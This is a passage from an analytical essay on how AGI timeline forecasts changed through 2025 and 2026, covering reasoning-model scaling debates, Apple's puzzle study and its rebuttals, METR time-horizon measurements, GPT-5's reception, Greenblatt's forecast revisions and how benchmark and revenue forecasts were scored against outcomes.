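*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that larger tasks cost more whether a person or an AI does them. Suppose an AI does a $100 human task for $5 and later does an $800 task for $40. The AI's cost has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the human cost. If the second task instead cost the AI $400, its cost would have risen to 50% of the human cost, and the company could not repeat the gain many times. Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the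 first kind, where the AI remains much cheaper than a person, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. This was a judgement, as the paper's charts use invented data.

Ord was right that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer answers. Expecting slower progress as a result was defensible, but it gave too little weight to falling prices, which *Scaling inference* had already noted. The prediction then failed on METR's tasks, where progress sped up.

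### Skills that stayed in mathematics and code

Wiblin observed that models trained on mathematics and code did not suddenly become able to book a flight or successfully organise an event. Ord suggested this might be because pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter stories, while reinforcement learning teaches whatever the company picks. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe.

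In small experiments, skills transferred only partly to new problems, even within programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a small model that had learned to write programs simulating bouncing objects. The model could handle changed settings and combine skills it had learned separately, but its score stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths.

How much this should have moved a forecaster's date depends on how much the forecaster had been counting on transfer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that skills will spread freely, and an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if they do and 40% if they don't. The overall chance of AGI by then is 50%, and it falls to 40% once free transfer looks ruled out. If the forecaster assigns about five percentage points to each year around 2030, the median moves from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032.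 A forecaster who had never expected free transfer had no reason to change the date.

The finding held up better than the predictions of delay that people drew from it. Companies did not have to wait for skills to spread, because they could train directly on messy tasks. Wiblin attributes the greater independence of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code to Anthropic training for it, and Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o3 has gone into subjects beyond mathematics and code. But ability remained uneven. METR cautioned in 2026 that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap one would expect if each field needs its own training.

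### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight.

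On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

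*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long Tower of Hanoi answers short because of output limits. When he asked for a program to solve the 15-disk version, several models produced one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

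Lawsen was right that some River Crossing cases were impossible, and the Apple team dropped them from a revised version. Output limits explain much less of the models' failures. Lawsen's corrected estimate was ten tokens per move, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, models made their first wrong move at around move 40. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models failed even though none ran out of space.

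Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. It easily solved the River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

Models can also collapse on long puzzles because of small slips. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is then

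H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If s, the chance of getting every step right, is set at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete 69 steps, and a model that is 99.9% accurate can complete 693. An accuracy of 99.73% per move gives these results for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
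| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4% |

The model in this table is equally accurate on every move, but its scores collapse between seven and eleven disks. However, a constant error rate can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, and it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Sinha and colleagues then tested long tasks directly by giving models a list of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, against 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that combined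 many model calls to finish a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake.

The Apple result was weak evidence for a later AGI date even in June 2025. The researchers banned tools, which is reasonable in a study of reasoning, but an employer would let the AI write a program, and models could already write one that solved this puzzle. The result did support the narrower conclusion that models of the time were too unreliable for long chains of steps, though their reliability improved quickly.

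### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

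An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score with one attempt | Expected share solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model 20 times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer find an answer that the base model could find in repeated attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can help it reach new ones.

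If that were true of the best models, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve, and progress from larger pretraining runs had slowed. That was a fair reason to be cautious about early dates, but not to predict a long delay. The models tested were small by the standards of leading companies, and the researchers limited their claim to current methods. Raising a success rate from 2% to 80% is also very valuable, because employers want work they can rely on.

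Later studies found conditions under which training does add new skills. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning builds new complex skills only when the base model already has the component skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that the model must also occasionally reach a complete solution by chance. In tests on three small models, some that had mastered every component skill learned nothing because they never combined them. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to start substantial gains.

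Cai and colleagues used a similar approach on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

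That agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about ordinary reinforcement learning, and with their view that a teacher model can add abilities. But it also suggests that a company can raise the ceiling with a small amount of guidance. No public test compares any of the largest 2026 models with its own base model in this way. Still, OpenAI's AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem shows that any ceiling is too high to justify the later dates that some people inferred from the 2025 result.

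### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued that models entirely lacked the ability to learn on the job. As Wiblin explains it, a new employee becomes far more useful over the first few months by finding out what works and what doesn't, often from one or two examples. An AI starts well but soon stops improving, because it does not build up knowledge and skill in the same way. This could explain why models impressed people in demonstrations but changed most workplaces so little.

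Patel's argument affects a forecast differently than a slower trend would. If on-the-job learning needs a method that nobody has found, AGI has to wait for a discovery, which can't be dated by extending a trend line. A forecaster who accepts this should keep some probability on early dates, in case someone finds the method soon, and move a good deal to much later ones. The Metaculus distribution changed in roughly this way between February and October 2025, when its upper quartile moved much further than its lower one. That change fits the argument but doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.

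Patel had identified a real weakness, and he reasonably doubted that models could replace employees without overcoming it. His argument also assumed, more doubtfully, that AI needs to learn as people do before it can do most of their work. A model that can finish a week's software work from a fresh start depends less on memory of earlier work, at least on tasks with clear instructions. Jobs that depend on years of knowing particular clients or colleagues are a harder test, and METR's tasks don't cover them. By November 2026, Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030, which suggests he no longer thought the problem would cause a long delay.

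### METR's developer trials

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of whether AI tools speed up skilled programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

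The result mattered for AGI dates because forecasts of rapid progress often assume that AI speeds up AI research. A 19% increase in time is a coding uplift of about 0.84. Anyone who had put uplift at 1.2 or 1.5 because programmers were enthusiastic had good reason to lower it, and Lifland's move to a later date that month was partly a response to the trial. The trial was much weaker evidence about the future, because it tested the tools of early 2025 on people who already knew their code thoroughly and so had little to gain from them.

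METR's February 2026 follow-up produced the estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo later took into account. Lifland and colleagues report that METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. They also cite a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. The earlier slowdown was therefore a poor predictor of how much even the next year's tools would help.

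The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is more lasting, and it also applies to the surveys of Anthropic staff. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that its growth is still informative unless the bias is also growing. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthen this to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually large jump in Anthropic's models. But even a constant bias can distort the result. If staff overstated their speed by a quarter at both dates, true uplift rose from 1 to 3.2, which would mean that AI gave no speed-up at the start and that a doubling time can't be calculated.

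## What GPT-5 was expected to show and what it showed

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is a good test of how forecasters respond to a single piece of news. At least two forecasters had estimated beforehand how well the model should perform. After METR measured its performance, both published what the result meant for their forecast AGI dates.

Public expectations were much higher than theirs. People had been waiting for GPT-4's successor since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that developing GPT-5 was straining OpenAI's computing capacity, and Altman announced a further delay in April 2025. Before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars. At the launch, he compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert in any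 subject.

### Greenblatt's advance statement

A few weeks before the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described which results would change his mind, in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025). He began with his earlier reasons for expecting a year of very fast AI progress. Reinforcement learning still used little computing power, so companies could scale it up quickly. OpenAI had perhaps not yet tried hard to train models on long software tasks. Some large pretraining runs also seemed to have failed for accidental reasons, so later ones might succeed.

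By July he had lost some confidence in all this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were weaker than they would have been in a year of fast progress, and no company had released a much better model built with larger pretraining. He had also come to think that OpenAI had trained o3 on software tasks more than he first believed, and that this training had not produced a very large gain.

GPT-5 would be OpenAI's first major release since o3, and it was rumoured to focus on practical software work. Greenblatt's view depended on GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks.

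| Result for GPT-5 | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Over 6 hours | 2025 has been a fast year, and the pace will probably continue |
| About 3 hours | GPT-5 is on the faster trend of 2024–25 |
| 2.75 hours | Greenblatt's own median forecast |
| Below trend | A strong case against a speed-up from reinforcement learning on software |

The trend figure started from o3, which had a horizon of about 1.5 hours and had come out four months earlier. Horizons had recently doubled every four months, which gives 3 hours. He lowered this slightly because early reports and Opus 4 had been disappointing. Six hours is two doublings above o3. An earlier version of the post gave 8 hours instead, because he had mistakenly put o3's horizon at two hours.

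The statement committed him to the direction of a change in his dates but not to its size. He recognised that a six-hour result would be unmistakable but that a model slightly below trend would be hard to identify, because METR can barely distinguish a two-hour horizon from a three-hour one. He therefore planned to look at several measures and to wait two to six weeks after the release. He also worried that he had not moved his dates enough for what he had already seen that year.

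In the replies, one reader objected that a method that has not worked yet may only need more time. The reader recalled that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, some people took the absence of a popular chatbot as a sign that language models had hit a wall. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had said GPT-5 would not include the methods behind its recent gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the release would not show the best the company could do. Greenblatt doubted that those methods would help much with software.

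### METR's measurement

METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5 | 2 hours 45 minutes | – |
| Wildeford's forecast for GPT-5 | 2 hours 54 minutes | – |
| Fast-progress case | 6 to 8 hours | – |

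Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025) gives the second forecast, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He published these figures only after the result was known, so they deserve less credit than Greenblatt's.

METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 1 to 4.5 hours. That range excludes the fast case but contains both forecasts, so the measurement could not show whether GPT-5 was on trend or a little below it. If horizons double every four months, GPT-5 was about one month behind Greenblatt's forecast and 5.5 to 7 months behind the fast case.

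Small choices in the measurement also matter. A reader of Greenblatt's post noted that leaving out spurious failures, which do not reflect the model's ability, raises GPT-5's time horizon to 2 hours 41 minutes, four minutes short of the forecast. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 200 days using METR's main figure, or in 140 days using the higher one if o3's score stays the same. The first rate is close to the long-run average and the second is much faster, so these two models alone were not enough to establish a change in trend.

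### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt published his new dates on 20 August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The dates are for the full automation of AI research and development, a different milestone from AGI.

| Full automation of AI research by | At the start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

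His estimated chance of a very early date fell by two-fifths, but his median hardly changed. If he gave about six percentage points to each year from 2033 on, his median moved from the start of 2033 to near the end of that year.

He made this change after a year of faster progress than usual. He estimated the doubling time of METR's time horizon as follows.

| Period | Days per doubling |
|---|---|
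| Long-run average | about 210 |
| 2024 | about 185 |
| 2025 up to August | about 135 |
| His forecast for the next two years | about 170 |

Progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but he had thought much faster progress was quite plausible. He also suspected that o3 had caused a single jump, after which progress returned to about its old rate. A forecaster can therefore reasonably lengthen a timeline after a year of above-average progress, if the earlier date depended on the chance that progress would be much faster still.

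The rest of the revision followed from the 80% horizon. Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Growing the horizon from 25 minutes to a work month of 167 hours takes about 8.6 doublings. At 170 days each, those would take four years, until late 2029. He expected at least another year, and more likely two, before AI could do all research engineering. After that, he expected it to take between three months and a year and a half before AI could do everything else.

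Full automation by the start of 2029 therefore required faster progress. Reaching month-long tasks a year before that would take a doubling of task length every 96 days, which Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance. Kokotajlo, who moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 that month, disagreed with him mainly about whether doubling times would get shorter. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that doublings would average twice his expected speed before that point, and reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%. GPT-5's score could not settle this, because they disagreed about tasks far longer than any model could yet do.

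A reader objected that Greenblatt was inferring too much from one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5", and that the release had only prompted him to write up his views on the year. On social media, Greenblatt (2025) attributed the update both to GPT-5 being slightly below trend and to not having seen fast progress in 2025.

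To see how both can be true, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of full automation by 2029 if 2025 is a fast year, and 16% if it isn't.

| Date | Chance that 2025 is a fast year | Chance of full automation by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 20% | 25% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 18% |
| After GPT-5 | 0% | 16% |

The probability falls by nine points, but GPT-5 accounts for only two of them, because the spring's models had already made a fast year unlikely. If GPT-5 had reached eight hours, the forecast would have risen from 18% to 60%. Conservation of expected evidence requires that a likely small fall be balanced by an unlikely large rise.

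Greenblatt soon revised his forecast of steady progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that in early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability for the end of 2028. Under his 2025 definition, the new figure was perhaps 26%, almost the same as in January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex had exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. With the later models included, the doubling time for 2025 was about three and a half months, rather than the four and a half he had estimated in August.

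He also found that he had underestimated time horizons on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. On such tasks a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so occasional errors do little harm.

### The launch and the talk of a wall

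Users found GPT-5 much less impressive than its benchmark results suggested. It was a group of models, with a switching system that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Altman admitting that the switch failed for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People posted examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and Fortune (2025) described users mourning models they had treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners. OpenAI soon brought older models back.

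Marcus reports that within the hour, the odds on the prediction market Polymarket of OpenAI having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14%. That bet was about which company would lead, so traders could sell without changing their views about AGI.

Some of the press treated GPT-5 as evidence about AI progress in general. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". On 12 August the New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), which presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that language models had stalled.

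Cal Newport, who wrote that article, based his case on a technical argument as well as on disappointment with GPT-5. On his own site, he explained that pretraining produced the leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 but later stopped giving such large gains. Companies then turned to post-training, the further training that includes reinforcement learning. Newport compared this to tuning up a car they had already built. He said post-training raised benchmark scores without improving usefulness as much as before. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

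OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that the company saw no diminishing returns from pretraining and had barely begun on post-training, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. METR, which does not sell models, judged in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI's ability to do software work on its own might recently have improved faster than the long-term trend.

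### Why the step looked small

Critics mostly compared GPT-5 with rivals a few weeks or months old. Their criticism had some basis, since Grok 4 scored 16% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5 scored 9.9%. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, argues that to judge whether progress had slowed, people should have compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, as they had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.

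Epoch AI made that comparison with METR's time horizons and found both gains consistent with the long-term trend. The last column here shows the time between releases divided by the number of doublings.

| Step | Time between releases | Growth in 50% time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36-fold | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25-fold | 6.2 |

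The second step was smaller in total but slightly faster per month.

When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter for the benchmarks behind his claim, he named two on which GPT-4 had already done well. On one of them, a coding test called HumanEval, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93%. GPT-5 couldn't have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points were left. But on SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

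GPT-5 was also less surprising because earlier releases had already shown most of the improvement since GPT-4. The time horizon grew from about five minutes with GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5, which is 4.8 doublings. Of these, 4.2, or seven-eighths, had already happened by o3's release in April. GPT-5 raised the horizon only by half over o3's, whereas GPT-4 had raised it from 36 seconds to five minutes after a similar interval, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

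In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz (2025) adds that many people judged the fast model when they should have judged the reasoning one. He quotes another commentator's view that OpenAI should have given o3 the name GPT-5. A release only four months after o3 was unlikely to meet the expectations that the name created.

These replies address the claim that progress had stopped better than Newport's complaint about usefulness. METR's tasks are well-defined software problems, and its July trial had just found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. A reader could accept that the time horizon was on trend and still doubt that the trend was strong evidence of AI's usefulness in ordinary work.

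### How much computing power went into GPT-5

GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, though Marcus took it as proof that nobody could honestly still believe "pure scaling" would lead to AGI. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably broke this pattern by using less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, a million times as many as GPT-2's entire training.

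Epoch AI's explanation is that the new post-training methods behind reasoning models could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Companies had typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. In a rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the old ones. Epoch AI says that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Altman similarly said OpenAI could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who would want it.

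Greenblatt still took the decision as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from more pretraining, and Wildeford thought it might support the same conclusion if GPT-4.5 had proved unhelpful as a base. To that extent they agreed with Newport, but unlike him, they expected the other sources of improvement to continue. Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

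### Headlines and forecasts compared

Forecasters' views changed far less than the headlines did. Wildeford wrote that AI was progressing exactly as fast as he had expected, and kept his median for AGI at 2033. Greenblatt's median for automated research moved by perhaps a year, mostly for reasons that predated GPT-5's release. The Metaculus median had reached 2033 before the release and was still there in late October.

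A forecast's distribution can change even if its median doesn't. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning could scale very quickly, which should make the earliest dates somewhat less likely. A reader of his post argued that news of on-trend progress should also make a forecaster more certain. If the distribution has a long tail of late dates and its mean stays the same, greater certainty moves the median later, towards the mean. The reader thought this effect might be very small.

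Investors in other AI companies mostly stayed calm too, according to a Bloomberg columnist cited in *GPT-5: Not quite ready to take over the world* (The Week, 2025).

The reaction in Washington was closer to the headlines. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and the policy specialist Dave Kasten found people there already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Obsolete connects this reaction with the decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz, who opposed the decision, doubts that GPT-5 caused it, because Sacks and the administration had been arguing for wider chip sales for months.

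## Whether AI progress fell short of the forecasts

If hype had led forecasters in early 2025 to predict AGI too soon, they should also have expected too much from the next year or two. Nobody can score an AGI date yet, but many forecasters also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons for 2025 and 2026, and most of those results are now known.

### A survey at the height of the excitement

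AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, surveyed 421 people on how far AI would progress in 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through.

Epoch AI later scored the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Critics of hype had this kind of person in mind, and the respondents answered when reasoning models were at their most impressive.

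The last column gives the actual gain as a share of the gain they expected.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
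| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark that finished below the median forecast. Measured from o3's score of 71.7%, models made 56% of the expected gain. Epoch AI thought this might be chance, but found it puzzling because the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Anthropic often put this benchmark first when it announced a new model, so people who followed the announcements may have seen this unusual result more often than the others.

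Two of the better results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

Revenue beat the forecast by the widest margin, partly because AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure that was too low. That figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the three companies' combined total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer. These ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

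Respondents did overestimate public concern. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores give a rough check on whether the o3 announcement made people too optimistic. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from those who answered after it was about 10% above, so about three-quarters of the rise was justified in hindsight. This is one benchmark and the two groups were different people, but the results suggest that the announcement moved expectations from much too low to slightly too high.

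Respondents who expected AGI early tended to forecast faster benchmark progress than the others, but their forecasts were almost as accurate. Those who expected fully capable machines by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected them later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

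Some prominent forecasters who expect AGI early slightly overestimated progress on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in a forecasting survey and two colleagues 10th and 16th, though it lists only staff who agreed to share their names. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but expected revenue of only about $17 billion.

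### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for the following year had larger errors and mostly underestimated progress. In October 2026, Todd compared a range of them with what had happened.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
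| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most LEAP forecasters | About 3 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts missed, but they were higher than those of most LEAP panellists, so the panel as a whole missed by even more. The outcomes for Todd's other three formal forecasts fell within the stated range. Todd also thinks a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

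The FrontierMath forecasts fit poorly with the hype reading. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, after the Metaculus median had moved out to 2033, and expected 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who answered during the excitement around o3, had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right. On this benchmark, the forecast from the supposed peak of hype was much more accurate than the one from the sober period that followed. The two forecasts came from different people, but hype should have made the earlier one less accurate.

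The most recent time-horizon forecasts are LEAP's, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Todd says AI had already reached the forecasters' 3 hours in April. The May figure passed only the public's median, but it was within half an hour of the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

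The experts expected growth that was too slow. The increase they forecast, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, as in METR's older trend. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028.

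Faisal reports a time horizon of one work week for the best models in November. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was still the same as for GPT-5, the models' 80% horizon was about seven hours. That is twice what LEAP's experts expected for the end of the year and close to their eight-hour milestone.

METR's measurements have become less exact as models have improved. Its results page warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was using in May. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could then be anything from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. But the same error would affect earlier models too, and the doubling time changed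 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The forecasters were wrong about growth, which METR's data measure more reliably than individual horizons.

Cotra made the same mistake to a lesser degree, predicting in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had given only a little weight to the possibility that the faster recent trend would last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March the prediction looked much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

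Cotra had also listed ten practical tasks, five that AI would probably manage during 2026 and five that it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written in August, estimates that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, with several systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach, and even planning a child's birthday party was doubtful. Cotra notes that tasks chosen for being easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

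Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as continuing the trend of a rise from 2% to 4%, but steady progress at low scores looks more like doubling, which would take 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would make a forecaster underestimate progress even in a year when people were excited about AI.

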